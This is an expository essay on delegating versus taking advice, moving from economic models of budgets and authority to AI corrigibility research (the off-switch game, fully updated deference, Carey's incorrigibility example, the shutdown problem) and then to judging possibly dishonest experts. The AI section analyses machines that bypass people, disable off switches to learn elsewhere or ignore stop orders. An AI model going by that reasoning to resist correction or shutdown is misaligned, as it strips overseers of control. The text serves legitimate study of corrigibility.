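| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.3 | Director's average loss |
|---|---|
| The manager decides freely | 0.090 |
| The director decides, with or without asking | 0.083 |
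| A mediator passes on the manager's report | 0.070 |
| The manager proposes a budget, and the director can veto it and set 0.5 | 0.069 |
| An intermediary with a bias of 0.15 decides | 0.066 |
| The manager decides, up to a limit of 0.7 | 0.054 |

The best of these is a spending limit. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that if the director can commit to a rule, no rule, even a randomised one, does better than letting the manager choose any budget up to 1 − b. With a bias of 0.3, the limit is 0.7, and the manager reaches it whenever the division needs more than 0.4. The average need in those cases is also 0.7, so the limit is what the director would choose knowing only that the need was above 0.4. This limit reduces the loss from delegating to b² − 4b³/3 and makes delegating worthwhile for any bias below 0.5. The threshold of 0.289 applies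 only to delegation without limits.

Dessein also finds that it is sometimes best to hand the decision to an intermediary. An intermediary with a bias of 0.15 is close enough to the manager to get some information, and close enough to the director not to misuse it badly. The manager can tell the intermediary whether the need is above or below 0.2, and the intermediary then sets a budget of 0.75 or 0.25 respectively. In a government department, a minister may have to use an intermediary, because informed junior officials report only to a senior one. Liang finds that the minister can then get the best result from setting a limit only if the senior official's bias is between the minister's and the junior's.

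A mediator has no power to decide but can still help by making reports less reliable. In the example, the mediator asks the manager whether the division needs less than 0.133. If it does, the mediator recommends a budget of 0.3. If it needs more, the mediator usually recommends 0.567 but recommends 0.3 about 13% of the time. A director who hears "0.3" can't tell whether the need is small. The director follows the recommendation because 0.3 is the average need in the cases where the mediator recommends it. This makes it safe for the manager to admit to a small need. Without the mediator, the same admission would bring a budget of only about 0.07, so the manager would not make it.

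In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) showed that a channel that sometimes replaces the adviser's message with a random one can have the same effect. They trace the idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases a pigeon in only one of two situations, so if none arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This doubt lets the two communicate in a case where they couldn't with reliable messages.

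Goltsman and colleagues proved that the lowest loss any mediator can achieve is b(1 − b)/3. At a bias of 0.1, that is 0.030, barely better than the 0.031 from asking directly and much worse than the 0.01 from delegating. A mediator beats full delegation only when the bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, and even then a spending limit does better. Mediation is therefore mainly useful to a deferrer that can't commit itself to letting the adviser decide. Goltsman and colleagues also found that when the bias is at most 1/8, two rounds of conversation can do as well as a mediator.

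### Keeping a veto

Dessein found that a decision-maker who lets an adviser propose a decision but keeps the right to veto it is typically worse off than if they had delegated fully, unless the conflict of interest between the two is extreme.

The budget example shows how a veto can do harm. Suppose the manager's bias is 0.1 and the budget will be 0.5 if the director vetoes the proposal. A director who knew the division needed 0.65 would accept a request for 0.75. But if the director accepted all such requests, a manager whose division needed only 0.58 would also ask for 0.75, because 0.75 is closer than 0.5 to the manager's preferred budget. The director therefore has to be suspicious of requests that are only slightly above 0.5. In one equilibrium, the manager asks for 0.9 whenever the need is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the director is just willing to accept. The director's average loss is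 then about 0.015, compared with 0.01 if the manager could decide freely.

At a bias of 0.3, unrestricted delegation causes such a large loss that the veto helps. The fallback also matters. If a veto led to a budget of 0.9 instead of 0.5, a manager with a bias of 0.1 could get any budget up to 0.9 and nothing above it. This is the best possible spending limit, and it reduces the loss to 0.0087. A fallback in the middle of the range interferes with proposals that the director would have been better off accepting, though it may seem more natural.

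Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007) gives a more favourable account of vetoes. In the model, an agent that expects a veto may stop proposing low-quality projects that it would carry out with full control. If such projects are common enough, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict. This seems closer to how investment committees work, where the main danger is often a project that should not happen at all. Dessein's result fits better when some action is necessary and the decision is how much to do.

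### Formal and real authority

Someone who can overrule an adviser may still have little control over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow its top executives, who may approve whatever the divisions propose.

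In their model, a principal and an agent consider several projects that look the same until someone investigates. Some would be very bad, so an uninformed principal would not pick one at random. If the agent has investigated and recommends a project, the uninformed principal does best to approve it, even though the agent may have chosen it for private reasons. A principal who has also investigated picks their own favourite. The agent therefore has real authority whenever the principal is uninformed. A principal with too much to supervise loses control without handing over any rights, and approves many projects that a better-informed principal would have refused.

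The model also gives a reason to delegate that does not arise in the budget example, where the manager already knows the need. Investigating takes effort, and an agent has less reason to investigate if the principal may overrule the result. Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth 1 to the principal, the agent's favourite is worth 0.8 to the principal on average, and the principal learns about the projects half the time. If the principal keeps formal authority and the agent learns about the projects 40% of the time, the principal gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.66, before subtracting the effort of investigating. If the principal delegates, an uninformed agent accepts the principal's suggestion, so if delegating raises the agent's chance of learning about the projects to 80%, the principal gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. Delegating is better for the principal only if it raises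 the agent's chance above about 53%.

A principal can also encourage an agent's effort by building a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Having too little time to check everything has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole argue that the best organisations always operate with some overload, because a principal who could easily check everything would discourage agents from finding things out. But less checking also lets an agent's poor proposals through. A principal that has stopped investigating for itself has in practice delegated the decision, even if it still thinks it is asking for advice.

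### When asking does as well or better

The case for delegating the budget depends on the director knowing the manager's bias, the manager knowing the division's exact need, and the manager being unable to do anything worse than choose its favourite budget. The last condition limits the director's loss to b². That limit no longer holds if the adviser can choose more harmful options, as the earlier example of the sixth box showed.

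Whether asking is better than delegating also depends on the other assumptions. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) cites an earlier finding by Ottaviani that asking is better when the deferrer is unsure of the adviser's bias. It also cites work by Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty in which the adviser sees only one of the factors that matter, and either arrangement can be better even if the bias is small.

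A director can do better with a less informed adviser. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that Dessein's ranking reverses if the decision-maker can restrict how precise the expert's information is, without learning what it says. Suppose the manager has a bias of 0.1 but learns only which quarter of the range contains the need. If it is the second quarter, the average need is 0.375 and the manager's favourite budget is 0.475. Telling the truth brings a budget of 0.375, while claiming the third quarter brings 0.625, which is further from the manager's favourite. The manager therefore tells the truth, and does so in the other quarters for the same reason. A fully informed manager would lie whenever the need was close to the top of a quarter, but this manager cannot tell when it is. The director's average loss is 1/192, or about 0.005, roughly half the loss from delegating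 to a manager who knows the exact need.

Delegating also loses its advantage when there are only two options. Garfagnini and colleagues show that when an uninformed decision-maker must accept or reject a project, asking for advice gives the same result as delegating if the adviser's bias is small, and a better one if the bias is so large that the advice becomes useless. They give the example of a bank whose loan officers typically earn a reward for each completed loan, while an underwriting department decides which loans to approve.

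For example, a fishing trip might gain 1 in good conditions and lose 3 in bad ones. The adviser's credence in good conditions is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The deferrer would want to go only if that credence were above 0.75, and would stay at home without advice. Someone pays the adviser an extra 1 if the trip succeeds, so the adviser recommends going at any credence above 0.6. A deferrer that hears "go" can infer that the adviser's credence is 0.8 on average, so going has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. It therefore follows the advice, and gains the same 0.08 on average, counting the times it stays at home, as it would if it handed over the decision.

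If the bonus is 4, the adviser recommends going whenever its credence is above 0.375. A recommendation to go then implies an average credence of only about 0.69, which is too low for the deferrer to go, so it stays at home whatever the adviser says. The deferrer gains nothing from asking for advice, but it would have lost 0.16 on average by delegating the decision.

In the budget example, the director could trim a request by exactly the suspected exaggeration, which stopped the manager from speaking plainly. But a deferrer who doubts a recommendation to take a trip cannot go on four-fifths of it. When the deferrer can only follow the advice or reject it, the adviser has less reason to worry about being only partly believed.

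Garfagnini and colleagues find that a deferrer with information of its own does strictly better by asking for advice than by delegating. In the form of delegation they consider, the deferrer decides when its own evidence is very good or very bad and hands over the cases in between. Asking can achieve at least as much, and it also lets the deferrer combine its own evidence with the adviser's report of how strong the case is. Requiring both parties to agree before accepting a project does worse than either, because an adviser that knows the deferrer can block a bad project is less careful about recommending it.

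Many choices involve more than one decision, so the deferrer can keep some and hand over others. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, shows that sharing control this way can make advice more informative when the decisions complement each other, as buying machines and hiring people to run them might. If the decisions are substitutes, such as two ways of meeting the same need, sharing control makes the advice worse, and one party should make both.

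## Why deference chosen for its usefulness can end

The director in the budget example delegates because doing so gets better results, and has reason to take the decision back once it no longer does. The same is true of any agent that defers only for that reason. This worries AI safety researchers, who want machines to let people correct them or switch them off, however capable the machines become. In their models the machine is the deferrer and a person is the adviser. The person need not be more capable in general, but knows better than the machine what the person wants.

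### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether a machine would still have that reason if its goal was to give a person what they want, but it was unsure what that was.

In their model, the machine is considering an act worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options:

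- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the act and wait. The person then allows the act, for a payoff of U, or switches the machine off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational person allows the act unless U is negative. By waiting, the machine therefore gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is not, so it never does worse than it would by acting or switching itself off. Its gain over the better of those two is

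$$\Delta = \min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\big\}.$$

The first term is the machine's gain over switching itself off, and the second is its gain over acting at once. Both are positive if the act could be either good or bad. As in Good's theorem, the machine benefits from seeing evidence before the choice is final.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a software assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time and gains 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, asking is worth 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40, so Rob should still ask, but the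 advantage is only 0.5.

All this depends on the person's decision being related to U. If lightning operated the switch, waiting would never be better than the best other option.

### When the person makes mistakes

In the running example, with 1 to win and 1 to lose, let p be the machine's credence that conditions are good, and suppose it is above one half. Let e be the probability that the person gives the wrong verdict, whatever the conditions. Acting at once is worth 2p − 1. Waiting is worth

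$$p(1-e) - (1-p)e = p - e.$$

Waiting is at least as good as acting when p − e ≥ 2p − 1, which simplifies to

$$e \le 1 - p.$$

If the machine acts, its chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so it should wait only for a person who is wrong no more often than that.

| Machine's credence p | Largest error rate it tolerates | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time |
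|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The person is equally reliable in every row, and the machine stops deferring only because it has become more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine that is certain of U will not defer to a person who makes any mistakes.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the values of acting and waiting for any beliefs about U, with separate error rates for good and bad acts. The distinction matters when the machine is confident. At p = 0.99, it should still wait for someone who lets through half of all bad acts, as long as they block no more than about one good act in 200. It should not wait for someone who catches every bad act but blocks one good act in 50. The machine can tolerate more errors when a bad act would do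 more harm. If a bad act loses 10 instead of 1, and the person has the same error rate for good and bad acts, the machine can accept a rate of about 9%.

People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows the act with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means more random choices. When β is 1, this person allows an act worth 1 about 73% of the time, and an act worth −5 less than 1% of the time. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

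$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where π′ is how quickly the chance of permission rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules what the machine would have done alone. The second term is what the machine would lose if the person overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because people tend to overrule bad choices. An example of a case where the second term is larger is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

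The machine may also misunderstand a reliable person. If Rob mishears 2% of Alice's answers in the second hotel example, asking is worth about 39.7, and he should book without asking. Neth adds that Good's theorem requires the machine to be certain it will update its beliefs correctly, which it cannot be, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which uses machine-learning models of a person's preferences, also allows for a person who has several aims and cannot rank the options.

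### Divided knowledge and several machines

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a machine has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the machine knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

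| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks permission but cannot describe the code, the person should refuse when using version 1.0 and agree when using version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The machine can raise the average to 1.75 by running code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asking only about code for version 2.0. The machine should therefore sometimes bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its aims. If it could tell the person which code it had, always asking would give an average value of 2.

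Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, it can be left to decide alone. A machine that has learned all that the person knows therefore does not need to ask. When neither knows everything the other knows, the effects are harder to predict, and giving the person more information can even make the machine defer less.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to several agents. In one version, a machine defends a computer network against an adversary and can ask a person who has seen the adversary's move. Suppose the machine can guard one of two entrances, gaining 1 if it picks the one under attack and losing 1 otherwise, and it assigns probability 0.6 to the attack being on the first. Guarding the first has an expected value of 0.2. If the person errs with probability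 e, asking has an expected value of 1 − 2e, so the machine should ask if e is at most 0.4, as before.

Dable-Heath and colleagues find that the defender should ask a fully reliable person whenever it is unsure of the payoffs, though it gains only if the person's answer might change its move. It never gains by asking someone who answers at random. They expect machines to ask less when there are more moves or more adversaries, because an unreliable person's answer then carries less information.

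The paper also covers the case of two machines that work for the same person. If neither machine's best move depends on what the other does, both become more willing to consult the person as the person becomes more reliable. But if the machines might be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best move depends on the other's, then under some conditions a machine consults the person less as the person becomes more reliable.

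### Fully updated deference

A machine that defers also learns from the person's verdicts, so p changes. Suppose the machine's credence p starts at 0.6, and a person who errs 10% of the time approves the act. Its credence rises to 0.93, and it will now defer only to someone who errs less than 7% of the time. If the person then thinks again from scratch and tells it to stop, the two verdicts cancel out and its credence returns to 0.6, so by its own calculation it should go ahead anyway. It would have reason to stop if the person had discovered something new, but it may not be able to tell whether they have.

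Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a general form of this problem, known as *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply by Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Russell's research group at Berkeley. The argument runs as follows:

1. The machine defers because what the person does is evidence about what the machine should aim for.
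2. The machine can also get such evidence in other ways, such as by watching people, without giving anyone the power to stop it.
3. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, the person's decisions tell it nothing new. It then acts on its best estimate, just as a machine with a fixed goal would.
4. A machine that foresees this already has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could learn first and pursue the goal more effectively later.

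Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the off switch being the machine's only source of information about its objective. If it had other sources, the machine might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. In the running example, waiting for the person is worth 0.5, but disabling the switch and studying the person's past choices would be worth 0.55 if the machine could learn enough for its own verdicts to be right 95% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture", as well as to whether the machine's confidence is justified.

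The objection does not show that such a machine would do harm, since a machine that has learned what a person wants may serve them better by ignoring a mistaken order. The danger is that it may have learned the wrong thing and be just as unwilling to stop. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It has a reason to ask people about the colour, but not about whether they want the paperclips.

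### Right and wrong models of what people want

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is desirable that uncertain machines defer only when they learn something from doing so. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that it is. A self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

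In one model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot uses the orders to infer what the person wants. If the robot's assumptions are right, acting on its best inference does at least as well on average as always obeying. The two do equally well only if the person never makes mistakes. In simulations, the robot disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. Less rational people had more to gain from its disobedience in the long run, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

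These results can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something people care about. Suppose a delivery robot considers only time and cost, and assumes people dislike both. When its owner orders a slower and more expensive route because it is quieter, nothing in the model can explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing considerations disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Irrelevant extra considerations made robots more obedient and did much less harm. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many considerations to one with too few.

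They also propose a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders, say, and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each one would lead it to make the same choice. With an adequate model, the choices should nearly always match, so if they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved the results of robots whose models were missing considerations and did not worsen the results of the others.

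Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that such safeguards still rely on too much of the machine working properly. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to serve a person whose goals it must learn. In the paper's main example, a safe act is worth 1 to the person, and a risky act is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be, which would make the machine take the risky act to be worth either 2 or 54.

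The faulty machine is still uncertain, but about the wrong thing. It rates the risky act above the safe one whatever the person says, so it treats an order to stop as a mistake and ignores it. This leads to disaster 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in all the other cases together.

Carey also describes a fault that the obedience test would miss. Suppose a machine cannot distinguish two actions and always performs the worse one on its own. It sees the person choose what looks like the same action every time, and concludes that it can predict the person perfectly. If the better action is shutting down, the machine will never shut down again after the test.

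Milli and colleagues largely agree about the present, since they recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models improve. Carey's objection seems stronger on shutdown, because people most need an off switch when the machine's model is wrong.

### Keeping the machine uncertain

If a machine stops deferring once it is no longer uncertain, designers could try to keep it uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an AI system must represent uncertainty in order to defer. But a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful. If good evidence supports a credence of 0.99 but designers have fixed the machine's credence at 0.6, it will wait for a person who errs 10% of the time. Its expected payoff will then be 0.89, instead of the 0.98 it would get by acting. Hadfield-Menell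 and colleagues found that this kind of loss grows with the number of options the machine has.

Uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't make deference last either. If the person's behaviour is unrelated to what the machine should aim for, the person's decisions carry no information about that aim. If the two are related, the machine can learn about the aim by watching the person. Deference lasts only if the person keeps knowing something that the machine can't find out as well in another way.

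That may be true for a long time, because people's wishes change and new kinds of decision keep coming up. A machine may also doubt its own reasoning. If its credence is 0.99, but it thinks there is a 10% chance that this figure is worthless and should be replaced by 0.5, its overall credence should be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.94. It then tolerates errors about 6% of the time instead of 1%. But it could settle some of these doubts by checking its record, and it can't allow for faults it has no way of representing, such as Carey's sign error.

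### Deference as a fixed commitment

The other reply is to make the machine value deference apart from its results, so that it would let people stop it even when it expected this to be a mistake. A simple way to do this is to give it a bonus for waiting, but a fixed bonus has less effect as the stakes rise. In the running example, a machine at p = 0.99 with a bonus of 0.2 would tolerate an error rate of 21%. If the stakes were 100 instead of 1, the same bonus would raise its tolerance only from 1% to 1.2%.

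*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated "child" that learns to care for a "mother" who supervises it. If the child could, it would switch her off whenever the reward for caring was below about 82% of the reward from its own pursuits. She would be safe only if the reward for caring grew with the child's other rewards.

A bonus that is too large causes the opposite problem. When Carey gives the machine a large bonus for shutting down, even a sound machine shuts itself down and achieves nothing. If the bonus exactly matches the reward the machine expects from carrying on, the machine accepts shutdown when avoiding it would bring a small loss, but avoids shutdown when that would bring a small gain. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that this difficulty is widespread. They show that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming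 conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking the machine's values instead of adding them up. The machine would first satisfy its safety values, including obedience to shutdown, and consider its task only when choosing among the options that remain. No reward from the task could then outweigh deference. But under a strict ranking, a machine that can always make disobedience slightly less likely may never get to its task. Designers would need to state the safety values as conditions the machine can fully meet.

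Carey's preferred solution is a small, separate module that shuts the machine down on command and is simple enough for programmers to verify. In the example with the sign error, automatic obedience to a shutdown order raises the machine's value from below 0 to 0.9, because the person orders the safe act and shuts the machine down if it starts the risky one. This fails if the machine can avoid being in a position to receive the order, so it must also have no incentive to get around the module.

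A fixed commitment to defer does worse when the machine is right, but it can still benefit the person overall. Suppose the machine is 99% confident that an act is good, the person misjudges acts 10% of the time, a good act gains 1, and a bad act loses 10. If the machine's confidence is justified, making it wait for the person's verdict loses 0.009 on average. If such acts are good only 70% of the time, making it wait gains 2.63 on average. The person should therefore want the commitment if there is more than about one chance in 300 that the machine is this overconfident. The calculation assumes that whoever controls the switch gives honest verdicts. This assumption matters because a machine committed to deferring can't stop when the verdicts are dishonest.

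## How to reason about an adviser who may be dishonest

Committing to defer to an adviser is worthwhile only if the adviser gives honest verdicts, and the deferring agent can rarely be sure of that. It can assign a probability h, the adviser's *credibility*, to the adviser being honest. It also has to guess what the adviser does when dishonest, which can matter as much as h.

### Two ways of lying

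In the fishing example, acting alone is worth 0.2 and following an honest adviser is worth 0.5. Suppose a boatyard pays dishonest advisers to say "go" every time. Someone who follows such an adviser always goes, which is worth 0.2. If the deferrer doesn't know whether its adviser is honest, following the advice is worth

$$0.5h + 0.2(1-h) = 0.2 + 0.3h.$$

This is never less than 0.2, so the deferrer loses nothing by following the advice. It would have gone anyway, and a paid adviser only tells it to go.

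Now suppose that a dishonest adviser always reports the opposite of what it believes. Following it loses 0.3 on average, so following an adviser of unknown honesty is worth

$$0.5h - 0.3(1-h) = 0.8h - 0.3.$$

This beats acting alone only when h is at least 0.625. At that level the adviser's reports are right 60% of the time, which is also the accuracy below which an honest but less accurate adviser stops being useful.

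The deferrer can also do the opposite of what the adviser says, and it should if h, the probability that the adviser is honest, is below 0.375. Between 0.375 and 0.625, it should ignore the advice and go. At exactly 0.5, hearing "go" leaves its credence at 0.6, even though the adviser is as well informed as before. Good's theorem implies that listening does not harm a deferrer that judges h correctly. But a deferrer that puts h at 0.9 when it is 0.5 will follow the advice and gain an average of only 0.1, instead of the 0.42 it expects.

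### Higher stakes require more trust

If a bad trip has a value of −3 instead of −1, then without advice the deferrer would stay at home, because going is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. An adviser that always says "go" can now do harm by changing the decision. Following an honest adviser is worth 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42, so following one that is honest with probability h, and otherwise always says "go", is worth 0.42h − 0.6(1 − h). This is better than staying at home only when h is at least 0.59.

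| Cost of a bad trip | Value of following an honest adviser | Credibility needed if liars always say "go" | Credibility needed if liars reverse their beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If the loss from a bad trip exceeds 13.5, no amount of credibility justifies following the advice, because even an honest adviser's mistakes would outweigh its successes. Jäger remarks that people choose their authorities more carefully when their lives depend on being right. The table shows why this extra care is reasonable even when the adviser and the question stay the same.

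### Advice against the adviser's interest

If dishonest advisers always say "go", only an honest one says "stay". Hearing "stay" therefore lowers the deferrer's credence that conditions are good to 0.14, whatever the prior probability h that the adviser is honest. Hearing "go" raises it to 0.93 if the adviser is certainly honest, to 0.72 if h is 0.5, and to 0.62 if h is 0.1. A deferrer that distrusts its adviser should still take advice very seriously when it goes against the adviser's interest.

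The advice is also evidence about whether the adviser is honest. An honest adviser says "go" only 58% of the time, while a dishonest one always says it. If h, the probability that the adviser is honest, starts at 0.5, hearing "go" lowers it to 0.37 and hearing "stay" raises it to 1.

These figures depend on knowing the adviser's interest. An adviser who says "stay" may be working for a rival boatyard. An adviser who expects to give advice again may give up a small commission today to be believed about something larger later.

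### Telling who knows more

An honest adviser is no help if they know nothing about the subject. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two supposed experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records.

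A layperson usually cannot check the premises of an expert's argument, or how well those premises support the conclusion. But the layperson may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of superior knowledge. Quick and fluent replies are weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one, as they do in adversarial courts.

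Credentials are easier to check. They show that established members of a field were satisfied with someone's training, so they are only as reliable as those members' judgement. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

Information about an expert's interests is also fairly easy to find. Goldman reports a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The company-funded researchers may have distorted their results, or companies may have paid mainly for studies of their most promising drugs. The difference does suggest giving extra weight to an unfavourable result that a company paid for. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for outsiders to detect. If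 researchers competing for money all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, for example, other experts in the field will confirm the exaggeration.

In politics, people often look for advisers who share their values, and some philosophers discussed in Woodard's *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?* defend deferring to members of one's own party for this reason. One of them, Neil Levy, argues that people decide whom to believe by looking for signs of competence and benevolence, and that a shared political outlook is a sign of benevolence. Woodard objects that people often get their values from their party instead of choosing a party that fits their values. In that case, shared affiliation is poor evidence that the adviser wants what the deferrer would want on reflection. It is also weak evidence of competence. Woodard cites research suggesting that people must already know a lot to identify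 the right people to defer to.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. A layperson can check some past answers that they could not have worked out themselves, because a question that is hard at one time can become easy later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car now starts. A correct answer is unlikely to be luck when there were thousands of possible answers. Once a layperson has verified a few experts this way, they have reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

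The difficulty is that laypeople can seldom get such records. A juror cannot go and investigate the past performance of two expert witnesses.

Deferring to the people with the best track records can make a group less accurate, even when everyone can see everyone else's full record. In *Track Records*, Huang simulates scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, with some random error. They also give some weight to the average opinion of the colleagues who have predicted best so far. In a comparison version, the scientists still rank each other but rely only on their own evidence. The scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate overall, and the people they trusted most were less reliably the most accurate, because the group settled too early on the opinions of a few members. This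 weakens the case for simply trusting whomever the members of a field trust most.

### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

In some fields, outsiders have nothing to check. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field *obvious* if ordinary adults can recognise success in it. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target or whether planes stay in the air. In a *subtle* field, such as number theory, good work and rubbish look alike to outsiders. An outsider can still judge a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. Nuclear reactors work, for example, and the engineers who build them rely on particle physics. A *cognitive island* is a subtle field with no such link. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples.

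The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are useless as advisers, because anyone able to recognise one does not need the advice. Nguyen replies that this overlooks everyone between the complete novice and the perfect expert. Someone may have a friend who reaches the same moral conclusions as they do, but much faster, and may rely on her when a decision is urgent. Someone who is insensitive about race but otherwise a good judge can pick an adviser on race who has proved sensible on other moral questions.

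A person on a cognitive island judges advisers partly by how often they agree with the person's own opinions. For yes-or-no questions, if the person is right with probability p and the adviser with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Someone who judges advisers by how often the advisers agree with them will favour the more accurate adviser only if they are right more than half the time themselves. If the questions are yes-or-no and everyone's errors are independent, a person who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions and with a 20% accurate adviser on 38%, and so will prefer the better one. A person who is right only 30% of the time will agree with them on 34% and 62% respectively, and so will prefer the worse one.

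Agreement alone also cannot show that an adviser is *better* than the person it advises. Nguyen suggests looking at how the agreement came about. If the adviser keeps producing arguments that change the person's mind, and the person's earlier views look naive in retrospect, the person has reason to think the adviser knows more.

But the person still uses their own judgement to assess those arguments. If that judgement is badly wrong, they will choose bad advisers, who will make it worse. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and stresses that it can happen without anyone being lazy or malicious. Experts can't settle public disputes on a cognitive island, because the two sides will choose different experts.

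Nguyen discusses computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which listening to everyone equally worked only if people's confidence was a good sign that they were right. Otherwise, it spread the most entrenched beliefs. Nguyen sees no easy escape from a true cognitive island, but even a weak link to a field with visible results would give a person some way to discover that their judgement had gone wrong.

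### When a second opinion adds support

It is natural to trust whichever side has more experts. Goldman shows that this can be a mistake. Let X and Y be the events that two advisers endorse a claim H. The support that their agreement gives to H depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(X \wedge Y \mid H)}{P(X \wedge Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \wedge H)}{P(Y \mid X \wedge \neg H)}.$$

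The last fraction measures how much the second adviser's opinion adds. If the second adviser blindly follows the first, the fraction equals 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. The fraction also equals 1 if the second adviser agrees only some of the time but is just as likely to agree when the claim is false as when it is true.

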